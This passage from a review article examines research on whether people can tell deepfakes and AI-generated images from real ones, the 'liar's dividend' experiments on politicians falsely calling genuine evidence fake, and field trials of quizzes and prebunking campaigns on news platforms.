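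Groh and colleagues found that sound and pictures helped people tell real speeches from fake ones. Accuracy was 57% for transcripts, 81% for audio and 86% for video with sound, because viewers could notice how a politician spoke as well as what he said. The two studies asked different questions, since a person can think a clip is fabricated and still believe the story. Neither found video more deceptive than text. But the benefit of sound and pictures depended on flaws in the fakes, and a better synthetic voice had already reduced it by 2023. The 2020 result is therefore weak evidence about clips from today's generators.

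In a second experiment, Barari, Lucas and Munger asked the same people to tell deepfakes from real news clips. Party loyalty affected their judgement of the real clips more than of the fakes. Half of the Republicans, but only 20% of the Democrats, thought a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting at a deal with Russia's president was authentic. For a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about Covid-19, the figures were 81% and 58%. People were already rejecting unwelcome authentic video before free tools could generate convincing clips.

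Groh and colleagues later reused 12 of the clips, which allows a rough test of whether the public has learned. In 2020 the most successful group, people who knew a lot about politics, judged about 60% of the clips correctly. About three years later, Groh and colleagues' participants correctly identified 85% of the real clips and 83% of the deepfakes. Better generators can't explain the change because the clips were reused, so viewers may have improved.

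It is only a hint, because the participants, instructions and mix of clips differed. Some clips were satire or openly discussed synthetic media, and people may have seen them before. Even if viewers improved, they learned to recognise fakes from 2020 or earlier. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection "a moving target" because people pick up new cues while the generators improve.

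### Practice with feedback

Judging more items does little by itself to improve accuracy. In the SLED-1400 test, people were right 63.2% of the time on their first five images and 64.2% on their last five. Those who took longest over an image were less accurate, probably because they were looking at images they couldn't decide on. Pavão found only limited improvement among people who repeated the test.

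Telling people the answer after each item may help slightly. Groh and colleagues did this in their first experiment, and accuracy rose by 0.12 percentage points per item, or just under four points over the 32 items. Every participant was told the answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five lessons or to none, then showed each of them five real images and ten synthetic ones. One group practised on ten images and learned after each whether they had been right. They then identified 60.0% of the fakes, compared with 61.3% in the group without a lesson, and accepted about the same share of real images. A replication with 600 people also found no significant gain from this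 practice.

Ten images may be too few. A 2022 study by Nightingale and Farid used 128 faces, according to Geissler and colleagues. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy in that study was near 50% without help and 59% among other participants who got feedback and a short lesson on typical flaws. Because those participants got both, the gain can't be credited to the feedback alone.

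People learn less about spotting fakes from ordinary scrolling than from any of these exercises, because they seldom find out which videos were real, and each fake they accept without being corrected is practice at making the same mistake.

### Short lessons on what to look for

Pointing out typical flaws works better than feedback alone. Another group in Geissler and colleagues' study saw five synthetic images with an explanation of the error in each, such as merged hands or a saucer floating under a cup. Rehman and colleagues gave 184 people a test of 32 faces and randomly assigned them to training or a coffee break halfway through. The training taught people to check a face region by region for flaws such as mismatched earrings.

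| Group | Authentic images judged correctly | Fakes judged correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehman and colleagues: coffee break | 78.4% | 58.3% | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Rehman and colleagues: training | 63.2% | 79.1% | 1.15 | −0.24 |
| Geissler and colleagues: no lesson | 84.0% | 61.3% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Geissler and colleagues: practice with feedback | 84.3% | 60.0% | 1.26 | 0.38 |
| Geissler and colleagues: how generators work | 84.0% | 64.5% | 1.37 | 0.31 |
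| Geissler and colleagues: explained examples | 80.0% | 74.3% | 1.49 | 0.09 |

Rehman and colleagues' training raised the share of fakes caught by about 21 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy on real faces by 15. Based on values calculated here from each group's average accuracy, most of the change was in c, which measures the tendency to call faces fake. The ability to tell real faces from fake ones, measured by d′, rose by only about 0.15. Overall accuracy was 71.1% after the training and 68.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

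The explained examples did more to help people tell real images from fakes. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons didn't make people more sceptical of real images, but their own test of this was inconclusive. Accuracy on real images was four percentage points lower after the explained examples than with no lesson, and the data were compatible with a fall of up to nine points. In the replication, however, the same lesson raised accuracy on fakes from 68.5% to 81.1% and left accuracy on real images at about 83%.

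Two weeks later, the gain in the main study was no longer statistically significant. The gain persisted in the replication, where people who had taken the lesson caught 77.5% of fakes, compared with 68.9% for those who had no lesson.

Gray and colleagues tested a five-minute lesson that combined examples of flaws in synthetic faces with ten rounds of feedback. Ordinary viewers who took it caught 51% of the synthetic faces, compared with 31% among those who didn't, and their d′ was higher (−0.07 compared with −0.49). Trained viewers were also more suspicious in general, but general suspicion can't help when people see a real face and a synthetic one side by side and have to choose the fake. In that version of the test, trained viewers were right 48% of the time and untrained viewers 42%. The lesson therefore taught them something, but only enough to bring them up to the level of guessing.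 This evidence is weaker than that from the two randomized experiments because Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained people separately.

None of these three studies trained people on one generator and then tested them on a later one. Rehman and colleagues did compare faces from an older type of generator, the GAN, with faces from a newer type, the diffusion model. Training raised detection of GAN faces from 25% to 63%. It made no clear difference for diffusion faces, but people had caught 89% of those before training and had little room to improve.

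The gains will probably shrink as AI tools improve, because all three lessons taught people to look for visible flaws. Gray and colleagues say that their lesson depends on the images having such flaws.

### Frequent users of the tools

If using generative AI tools teaches people to spot fakes, frequent users should do better than others. In Xue and colleagues' study, people who reported more use of generative AI were more accurate, but their confidence was higher still. Few participants used many different tools often. The average answer across ten tools was 1.43 on a scale where 1 meant "never" and 2 meant "sometimes".

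In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), before any training, analysts who rarely used generative AI called 40.5% of real images synthetic, while daily users did so for only 18.5%. Overall accuracy differed much less, at 68.4% for rare users and 72.4% for frequent and daily users combined.

If half the images were synthetic, these figures imply that the rare users caught about 77% of the fakes and the heavier users about 63%. The heavier users would then have been slightly better at telling real images from fakes (a d′ of about 1.2 against 1.0) and far less suspicious. This fits Tulin and colleagues' finding that Canadians who already knew about generative AI were less likely to call news false, but it also suggests that frequent users may miss more fakes.

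After adjusting for other digital skills, Geissler and colleagues found no sign that people who rated themselves as more experienced with image generators caught more fakes. That adjustment could hide a real benefit if people gained those skills by using the generators.

The studies also differ on who learns most from instruction. Among the analysts, training raised accuracy by 7.2 points for frequent users and 2.9 for rare users, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. In Geissler and colleagues' main study, written tips helped experienced users less, perhaps because they already knew the common errors.

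None of these comparisons can separate learning from self-selection, because people who choose to use generative tools may have differed from others before they started. Barari, Lucas and Munger found that people with more digital literacy were better at detecting deepfakes in 2020, when few of them could have used a video generator. Such people may well have been among the first to try these tools.

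An experiment could solve this by giving the tools to a randomly chosen group, but nobody appears to have published one that tested people on both authentic items and fakes. Nobody seems to have published such a test of classroom exercises in which students make deepfakes, either. Geissler and colleagues' explanation of how generators work is one substitute, since it conveys some of what a user might learn, but it produced no significant gain in either the main study or the replication.

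Watching a fake being made is a closer substitute for hands-on use. Geissler and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and others in which people watched real faces change step by step into synthetic ones and became more accurate at telling the two apart. In the same research, repeated lessons on the flaws in synthetic faces made people more likely to call any face synthetic. Chen and colleagues thought this was probably because the training included no real faces.

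People who make fakes at home are in a similar position, because they know that everything the generator returns is synthetic and have no authentic version to compare it with. This suggests that hands-on use should make people more suspicious, yet the frequent users in the analysts' study were less suspicious. Either making fakes teaches something different from studying their flaws, or less suspicious people are more likely to start using the tools.

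Researchers could test whether hands-on use helps people spot fakes by giving a random half of volunteers a paid subscription to a generative AI tool and a few things to make each week. After a month, they would test everyone on authentic clips and on fakes from a generator released since the trial began. The other half could still use free tools, so the trial would measure the effect of extra use rather than of any use at all.

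## Experiments on falsely calling real evidence fake

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody shown in the clips disputed them. A few researchers have tested the liar's dividend directly by showing people authentic evidence along with a false claim that it is fake.

### Denying a written report

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest set of these tests, five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal over a politician's offensive remark, usually about race, ethnicity or gender. The researchers used two Democrats and two Republicans who no longer held or sought office, so that the experiments wouldn't sway a real vote.

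In four of the experiments, some participants saw no reply from the politician. Others read a reply, written for him by the researchers, that called the story false or, if they had seen a video, called it a deepfake. One version stressed uncertainty, and Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, quotes its main line as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other version rallied supporters against opponents who "would say anything to hurt me". Participants then rated how far they agreed that they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score.

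Two of the experiments presented the scandal as text to some participants and as video to others. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each reply raised the support score compared with silence.

| Experiment | Evidence | People | Reply stressing uncertainty | Reply rallying supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | 1,249 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | 1,254 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
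| November 2022 | Text | 2,151 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | 2,146 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

Both replies worked against text reports. Across the four experiments that included a silent politician, the average gains after a text report were 0.17 for the uncertainty reply and 0.21 for the rallying reply. In February 2021, 44% of people who read about a silent politician said they wouldn't support him, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a reply.

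Schiff and colleagues had expected the rallying reply to work mainly on the politician's own party. It raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in that group, but also by 0.17 among people from the opposing party.

However, *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, which gives the full range of answers for three of the experiments, shows that the lie consistently won supporters only in the politician's own party. There, between 23% and 32% said they would support him if he stayed silent, and between 36% and 49% if he called the story false. In the opposing party, support didn't consistently rise, but the share who strongly disagreed that they would support him fell by 12 to 16 percentage points, and most of these people moved to milder disagreement or to neutral. An opponent who dislikes a politician slightly less will probably still vote against him, so the lie is mainly useful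 for keeping his own party's support.

The comparison with silence can't show whether talk of misinformation helps, because any reply might do better than none. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues therefore gave 2,996 people the uncertainty reply, a plain denial or an apology, always after a text report. The uncertainty reply earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It earned only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. (The 95% range, calculated here from the published test result, is roughly −0.03 to 0.15.)

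The comparison with a plain denial comes closest to testing Chesney and Citron's idea that denials are more credible because fakes exist. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes, and much of the gain in these experiments may be what a plain denial would have produced even then. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may also work better than they used to, because audiences now know about misinformation without being reminded, though their experiment couldn't test this.

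### Denying a video

The February 2021 result for video is the most reassuring in the series. The clips lasted about ten seconds and the text version was a transcript, so participants learned of the same remark either way. But the politician's replies differed slightly. After a text report he only had to deny the story, while after a video he claimed that it was a deepfake, which may have sounded less plausible because it implies that somebody took the trouble to make one.

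In the November 2022 repeat, the rallying reply did raise support after a video, but the uncertainty reply had no clear effect by itself. Schiff and colleagues had originally planned to analyse the two replies together. Combined, they raised support by 0.11 standard deviations after a video and 0.23 after text, using a support score that leaves out donations. By late 2022, calling a genuine video fake seems to have helped a politician about half as much as denying a written report.

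Awareness of deepfakes grew between the two video experiments. The share of participants who had never heard of software that makes fake videos fell from 22% to 8%. This fits Chesney and Citron's argument that public awareness helps liars, but it can't prove that awareness caused the difference in results. The second experiment took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger, and slightly fewer of its participants were independents (23%, compared with 27%). It also recruited people through a different survey company, and 96% of them passed both attention checks, compared with 44% in the first experiment, where some participants may hardly have watched the video.

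Other details fit the awareness explanation poorly. The uncertainty reply depends most directly on people knowing that fakes exist, but only the rallying reply began to work. Among people from the opposing party, the rallying reply worked better on those who knew less about deepfakes, according to the supporting material.

Schiff and colleagues suggested in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) that false deepfake claims might become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. The randomised trial of hands-on use proposed earlier could test this if it also showed every participant a genuine damaging clip, followed by either a denial or no response.

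Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to conclude that falsely calling a real video fake doesn't work. Participants in the American experiments had found half of the clips somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe information more when they have come across it before. At the start of 2024, the researchers showed German-speaking volunteers genuine clips of two American state politicians, a Republican and a Democrat, slurring their words during a speech. The viewers imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

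Viewers rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. They also rated the video from 1 (not technically manipulated) to 7 (technically manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided.

| Politician | Leadership after deepfake claim | Leadership after apology | Manipulation after deepfake claim | Manipulation after apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 4.39 | 2.97 | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Democrat | 4.07 | 3.01 | 4.12 | 3.32 |

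Leadership ratings averaged 1.22 points higher after the lie than after the apology. This difference is about one standard deviation, or ten times the advantage of lying over apologizing that Schiff and colleagues found for text reports.

The choice of comparison probably explains much of this. Someone who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed a failing that bears directly on leadership. After the deepfake claim, ratings were close to the middle of the scale, about what one might expect for a stranger. The lie may have cancelled the harm done by the video, or the video may have done little harm until the apology confirmed it. The experiment had no third group in which the politician stayed silent, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

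The sample was also small and young, with 182 people, most of them students, and an average age of about 30. The researchers had removed 44 others for careless answers. None of the participants could vote for either politician, and few would have had any loyalty to one. This made them impartial, but voters who know a politician may be more willing to excuse him, or may know enough to recognize the lie.

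The experiment shows that people can be persuaded to doubt a genuine video, at least when they know nothing about the person in it. Grohmann and colleagues knew of only one earlier series of studies, by Schiff and colleagues, that had tested whether falsely calling real evidence fake helps the liar. No further replication seems to have appeared since.

### Whether people believe the denial

A denial can restore support without changing what people think happened. In three of the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, the replies had no clear effect on whether participants said they believed "the story about the politician". That wording was ambiguous because, after a denial, "the story" could mean the scandal or the politician's account of it. In one of these experiments, people who believed the denial were no less likely than others to say they believed the story.

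In the last experiment, in November 2022, Schiff and colleagues quoted the remark and asked whether the politician had "really said" it. Of those who had read the report without a reply, 44% thought he had, compared with 36% of those who also read the uncertainty reply and 35% of those who also read the rallying one. Denials therefore seem to reduce belief in a true report. But more than half of the people who read no reply were already unsure or disbelieving, although nobody had told them the report was false.

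Grohmann and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The deepfake claim added 0.94 points to belief that the video was manipulated. Each extra point of that belief was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives 0.20 points, about a sixth of the total difference of 1.22. Most of the politicians' advantage therefore came from something other than changed beliefs about the video, most likely the damage apologising does to ratings.

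The division is only approximate. A single question measures belief imprecisely, which can make belief look less important than it is. On the other hand, the researchers randomly assigned the statements but not the beliefs, so people who had warmed to a politician may have become more inclined to think the video was fake.

Even after the Republican had apologised for his clip, viewers were undecided on average about whether it was manipulated, so the apology evidently didn't settle the matter for many of them. Their doubt may have been partly because slurred, halting speech can look like the result of editing, and because the researchers had defined deepfakes just before asking the question.

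Some loss of belief after a denial is reasonable, so to test whether audiences give denials too much weight, researchers would need to include fabricated scandals followed by honest denials. These experiments used only scandals based on real reports or footage. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that their result for video is also worrying, because people who won't believe a liar disputing a genuine clip may not believe an innocent person disputing a deepfake either.

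### When somebody else makes the accusation

An opponent can also call a politician's genuine words fake. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested this with 788 Dutch adults, who watched a real video of the European commissioner Frans Timmermans promoting the Green Deal, the European Union's climate plan. Two groups read an invented fact-check right after the video, two read one three days later, and a fifth group read none. One version of the fact-check said that the video contained inaccurate claims. The other said that the video was a deepfake that the "climate lobby" wanted to use to hide the truth about climate change.

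Calling the video a deepfake and calling it inaccurate both made it less credible. People found the deepfake accusation less believable, but it lowered the video's credibility about as much. This suggests that an accusation can raise doubts about a recording even among people who aren't convinced by it. The effect was still present after three days. A fact-check that arrived three days late also lowered the video's credibility.

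These effects were modest compared with the noise in the data. Three of the groups had seen only the video before the delayed fact-checks appeared, yet two of them already differed significantly in how credible they found it. Chance differences between groups could therefore explain some of the apparent effect, although the overall pattern is consistent with the other experiments. For example, Clark and Lewandowsky's participants gave less weight to a genuine confession after a warning that wrongly called it a deepfake.

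The accusation lowered the video's credibility most among people who considered climate change urgent. Hameleers and Marquart had expected the opposite, since these viewers were the most likely to agree with Timmermans. They suggest that people who care about an issue may pay more attention to apparent corrections. Credibility also had less room to fall among people who already distrusted the speech.

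Neither accusation changed support for the Green Deal. Many participants probably had settled views on climate policy that didn't depend on a short speech, so doubting the speech wouldn't change them. But a recording of misconduct may be the only reason people have for thinking badly of someone, in which case doubting it could change their opinion more.

### Trust in the media

A false denial accuses somebody of spreading a fake, so it might also reduce trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues found no significant fall in trust in any of the four experiments that compared the replies with silence. However, trust was already low, with only 23% to 33% of the people who read no reply saying they trusted the media.

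Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty reply than after an apology. The apology may have raised trust, rather than the lie lowering it, because a politician who apologises confirms that journalists got the story right.

Grohmann and colleagues found no significant difference in media trust between the deepfake claim and the apology, but their sample was too small to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. People who thought the clip was manipulated trusted the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and distrust of the media may have made them suspect the clip.

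These results are evidence against the idea that one false denial makes people distrust the media in general. They don't rule out a gradual loss of trust after many denials by politicians whom people follow for years.

### Fact-checking the denial

In one of their 2021 experiments, Schiff and colleagues tested whether a fact-check could remove the liar's advantage. All 2,518 participants read a text report of a scandal. Some then read the uncertainty reply, and others read the reply and a short statement from an unnamed, non-partisan fact-checking organisation. The organisation said the politician disputed the story, but that there was evidence he "did make the comments as originally reported".

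The reply alone raised support by 0.077 standard deviations compared with silence. With the fact-check added, support was 0.012 standard deviations lower than with silence. Schiff and colleagues conclude that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's dividend.

The evidence that a fact-check removes the gain from the lie is weak. The gain in this experiment was less than half the average for the series and only borderline significant, so the fact-check had little to remove. The difference between the groups with and without the fact-check was 0.089 standard deviations, about twice its estimated standard error, which is just enough to count as significant by the usual standard. The experiment doesn't show whether a fact-check would work as well against the larger gains found elsewhere, or when the denied evidence is a video.

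The conditions also favoured the fact-check, because every participant saw it immediately and the politician didn't answer it. According to the supporting material, real politicians may argue back and drown out the fact-checkers, and few people look for fact-checks themselves. Fewer than 2% of participants clicked on links about spotting fake news and deepfakes at the end of the survey. Hameleers and Marquart's results add another difficulty, since a liar can publish a fake fact-check that looks like a real one.

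Still, fact-checking a false denial may be easier than repairing the harm done by a deepfake, because the fact-check confirms a bad impression people have already formed rather than having to undo one. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 people and found that fake scandal videos seriously damaged an innocent politician's reputation. Fact-checks by journalists reduced that harm, but in the Pelosi and Buma experiment that Petrova described, fact-checks did not repair the damage.

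A trusted expert may be able to do the same job as a fact-checker. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* (Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht) describes a mock trial from September 2023 that used a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. The jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert witnesses, and deepfakes weren't central to their discussions. They did hesitate to rely on the video, but mainly because the person who made it wasn't available to testify. The exercise didn't compare juries with and without an expert, so it can't show how much the expert testimony helped.

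## Field experiments on platforms and newspaper readers

People in a laboratory experiment know that somebody is testing them, and they usually answer questions within minutes of a lesson or warning. A field experiment reaches people while they are doing something they would have done anyway, such as reading a newspaper or scrolling through Instagram. Researchers can record what people do as well as what they say, sometimes for months. But they lose much of their control. For example, a platform may let them ask only one question, or may not tell them who saw the lesson.

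### A picture quiz for newspaper readers

The most informative field experiment on synthetic media took place at Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) studied what the newspaper's readers did after learning how hard it is to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. One of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works for the newspaper.

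In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and 1% of its website's visitors through a pop-up window, to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers. Half, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image, and tried to identify the generated one. The other half saw only real photographs and had to say which countries they came from. Both quizzes used news pictures and took about four minutes.

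The AI quiz was very hard. Readers got 28% of its questions right, according to July 2026 slides in which Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) give fuller results. Random guessing would have scored 25%, because each question had four possible answers ("left", "right", "both" or "none"). More than a third of these readers got all three questions wrong. Readers in the other group got 88% of the questions right.

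Readers who took the AI quiz became more worried about disinformation. They rated the problem about 5.7 out of 6 on average, compared with 5.5 in the other group, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Their trust in news was also about 0.1 standard deviations lower. (The 2026 slides give 0.05, which is closer to the fall for a typical single outlet.) Trust fell for all six outlets and platforms in the survey, including public television, TikTok and Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, but the newspaper's average score of 2.9 out of 3 fell by only about 0.02 points.

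The same readers then visited the newspaper more often. Campante and colleagues could link the survey to browsing records for about 6,000 people. In the first three days, daily visits rose by 2.5% compared with the other group, or roughly one extra visit for every three readers over the whole period. The increase then shrank, and from the sixth day onwards it was too small to distinguish from chance in any single five-day period.

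After five months, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher in the AI quiz group, which means about a third fewer cancellations. The averages in the slides imply that roughly 90 people in that group had cancelled, compared with about 125 in the other group. This difference of about 35 people is statistically significant, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

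Oddly, the gap in retention kept growing after visits had returned almost to normal. Perhaps subscribers think about cancelling only when a payment or renewal is due, so a changed opinion of the newspaper takes months to appear in the figures. Campante's registration of the experiment, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), listed browsing and subscriptions among the main outcomes in advance. This makes it less likely that the researchers picked them because the results looked good, though the registration didn't specify how many days or months to count.

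These results complicate the idea of generalized distrust. Readers trusted news a little less, as the denial prediction implies, but they responded by reading more of a reliable newspaper. In the simulation by Acerbi and colleagues, accepting reliable news more often did far more good than rejecting misinformation. Extra visits bring that benefit only if readers believe what they read, and trust fell by just 0.02 points, which suggests that nearly all still did. The experiment didn't test whether readers became better at recognising fakes or more willing to reject a particular authentic photograph.

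### Why a trusted source might gain

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which readers want accurate information and each outlet's reports scatter around the truth. The wider this scatter, or variance, the less readers want the outlet. Generative AI raises the variance of ordinary outlets by an amount Δ. A trustworthy outlet can check material before publishing it, so its variance rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

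A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can help the trustworthy outlet. Suppose a newspaper has a variance of 1 and a social media feed has a variance of 2, and a reader divides attention between them in inverse proportion to variance. The newspaper gets 67% of the reader's attention. Fakes then raise the feed's variance from 2 to 4. The newspaper keeps out three-quarters of the extra noise (α = 0.25), so its variance rises only from 1 to 1.5. Both sources are now less reliable, but the newspaper's share of attention rises to 73%.

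This works only if the newspaper is good at checking. With these numbers, its share stays at 67% if it keeps out half of the extra noise and falls to 57% if it keeps out none. The example also assumes that the reader follows the news as much as before, because a reader who gave up on news would help neither source.

The model fits the seemingly contradictory combination of lower trust and more visits, but the evidence for its mechanism is weaker. If other sources lost more value than Süddeutsche Zeitung did, trust in them should have fallen further. Measured in points, trust in the tabloid Bild and in Instagram fell more than twice as far, but relative to how much answers normally vary, the falls were all similar. The researchers tracked visits only to Süddeutsche Zeitung, so they couldn't see whether readers turned away from other sources.

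Readers also got the quiz from Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, so they may have concluded that its journalists understood the problem. If they did, a quiz from a university or a technology company might not have increased their visits to the newspaper. Campante and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations, since the extra visits weren't to other surveys on the site and readers didn't click on more articles about AI.

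Visits rose by 2.6% over five days among people who found their quiz hard and by 0.5% among the rest. One would expect this if the quiz taught people that they needed help, but the difference could be due to chance. Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, a summary for a publishers' trade body, adds that readers who struggled with the AI quiz didn't lose confidence in Süddeutsche Zeitung and would pay 3.5% more for it. Willingness to pay didn't change among participants as a whole. The experiment didn't control who found the quiz hard, so those readers may have differed from the rest in other ways.

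A second, much larger trial could show whether a proper lesson has the same effect. For *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), Campante and colleagues planned to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three equal groups in September 2025. One group would get a link to an article teaching them to spot deepfake videos, with a quiz and advice on what to look for in each clip. Another would get a link to a different article, and the third would get no email. The third group is a useful addition because it would help show how much of any increase comes from an email reminding people that the newspaper exists.

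The registry lists this trial as completed, but the July 2026 slides contain no results from it, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere. Its main outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether readers learned to recognise deepfakes. The slides do include a February 2026 survey of 1,683 people, described only as a different sample, in which the AI lesson had no detectable effect on concern or trust. Campante and colleagues don't specify which of the two trials these people had taken part in. Either way, at least four months had passed since the lesson, so any loss of trust may have worn off.

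### People without a trusted newspaper

The participants in the first trial already paid for a quality newspaper and gave it almost the highest possible rating for trust, so when they learned that pictures could deceive them, they had a source they could rely on. Someone who trusts no outlet in particular would learn the same thing without having an obvious source to rely on. In the model, such a reader sees no source with a low α, so every source gets worse and none becomes relatively more attractive.

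Differences among the newspaper's own readers provide little evidence about this. Heavy readers, who averaged 11.5 visits a day, made 2.3% more visits after the AI quiz. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, showed no increase, but their estimate is compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 20% rise. Light readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung are mostly subscribers too, and may trust it as much as heavy readers do. Only 1,004 people in the experiment were not subscribers, and the slides don't report their behaviour separately.

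*How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports two experiments in which reading news coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in print news. Most such coverage explicitly blames social media, which gives readers a specific source to doubt. The AI quiz didn't single out a source, which may be why trust in every source fell.

However, *It's All Fake News* (Rasul, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who were sceptical of established news outlets turned to alternative channels. Some of those channels may check their material carefully, but others may check little and be popular because they confirm what their followers already think. To a reader, following one of these channels could feel exactly like relying on a trusted newspaper. The model assumes that readers know which outlets are accurate, but many people evidently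 disagree about that.

The British experiment by Adena and colleagues had a broader sample. Replacing a real news photograph with an AI-generated one made little difference on average to demand for the outlet's newsletter. The experiment didn't include a lesson about fakes, so this is only a hint that people with no existing tie to an outlet respond less. A better test would give the AI quiz to a random sample of the population and track all the news they read afterwards, including news from unreliable sites.

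The Munich result is therefore good evidence that learning about fakes needn't drive committed readers away from reliable news. How far it applies to a whole country depends on how many people there have a source they trust, which varies widely between countries.

### Prebunking campaigns

Prebunking campaigns have reached far more people, including many who don't read newspapers. Researchers used social media ads to show users a short inoculation video about manipulation techniques, and later asked some of them to identify a technique in a headline or post. The table compares the results of three campaigns.

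| Campaign | People reached | Answers | Gain in recognising the technique | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, United States (published 2022) | About 5.4 million | 22,632 | About 5% | Within 24 hours |
| YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, European elections (2024) | Over 120 million | 304,565 | 1.53% | Within 48 hours |
| Instagram, United Kingdom (2025, published 2026) | 375,597 | 806 | 21 percentage points | 1 to 10 days later |

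None of these platform tests included an authentic or neutral item, so the campaigns measured something like the hit rate H but not the false alarm rate F. Despite their size, they can't help settle the laboratory dispute over whether inoculation makes people better at telling misleading items from authentic ones or more suspicious of both.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues ran the American campaign with Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats to open societies (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). One video covered emotional language and the other covered false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds, at about five cents each. The platform then showed a random 30% of them one question, such as which technique appears in a headline claiming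 that people must choose between improving education and tackling street crime.

The effect was slightly smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as worthwhile, and it varied widely between questions. The false dichotomies video clearly affected answers to the question about schools and crime, while the emotional language video made no difference to answers about a headline on an airline whose kindness to its passengers "will make you tear up". The University of Cambridge points out in its press release, *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*, that advertising on YouTube typically raises brand awareness by no more than 1%. By that standard 5% is impressive, but remembering a term from an advertisement seen the day before is easier than using it to judge the news.

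Some of the gain may also reflect who chose to watch. Viewers could skip the video after five seconds, and the inoculated group consisted of people who had kept watching. The control group contained users of the same general kind, but they had not been selected for their willingness to watch a video about manipulation. Only about 4% of the viewers who saw a question answered it, which could have added to the difference.

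The European campaign ran in five countries around the June 2024 elections and targeted people aged 45 and over. Moonshot, which organised the campaign with Google and Jigsaw, describes three videos in its report *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*. They covered scapegoating, discrediting opponents and taking material out of context. The third came closest of any video in the campaigns to addressing synthetic media, since Moonshot counts AI-generated content shown without context as an example of taking material out of context.

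The average gain in the YouTube surveys was less than a third of that in the American study. The video about discrediting opponents had no effect in Germany, and two of the three videos had none in Poland. Moonshot estimates that at least 1.5 million people became better at recognising manipulation. The estimate assumes that people who saw the advertisements on all three platforms learned as much as the YouTube users who answered the survey.

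Moonshot also ran a later online study with more than 19,000 people in 12 countries, and this one did include non-manipulative items. Viewers got better at telling manipulative content from other content, which is evidence against the idea that the videos only made people suspicious. But they watched because the researchers had asked them to, so the study shows what the videos can teach an attentive viewer. Before comparing the laboratory gains with the results on YouTube, Moonshot divided them by six, a ratio taken from earlier research. The two averages then nearly matched, at 1.61% and 1.53%, but the match depends heavily on dividing by six.

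The Instagram result looks far better than the others. van der Linden and colleagues showed users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, which used an invented headline linking yoga to cancer as its example. Afterwards, 59.6% of viewers correctly identified fearmongering in another headline, compared with 38.2% of the control group. Five months later, the gap was still about 22 percentage points.

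Several features of the study probably inflated this gap. The question offered only two answers, fearmongering and false dilemma, so people who guessed at random would have scored 50%. The control group scored lower, which suggests that the headline or the wording misled them. Instagram doesn't let researchers assign users to groups at random, so van der Linden and colleagues used birth months to form the control group, a reasonable substitute. But in the group shown the video, they tested only people who had watched at least half of it, about 12% of those it reached. Fewer than 1% of the users who saw the question answered it.

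If people who watch such videos are already more interested in manipulation, they would do better on the question even if the video taught them nothing, and they would still do better five months later. The effect of a lesson normally fades, but this gap stayed the same size, which makes selection a more likely explanation for at least part of it. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest instead that the gap lasted because a single technique is easy to remember. They acknowledge that the most motivated users may have been the ones who answered the second poll. Google's Jigsaw paid for the study and helped design the campaign.

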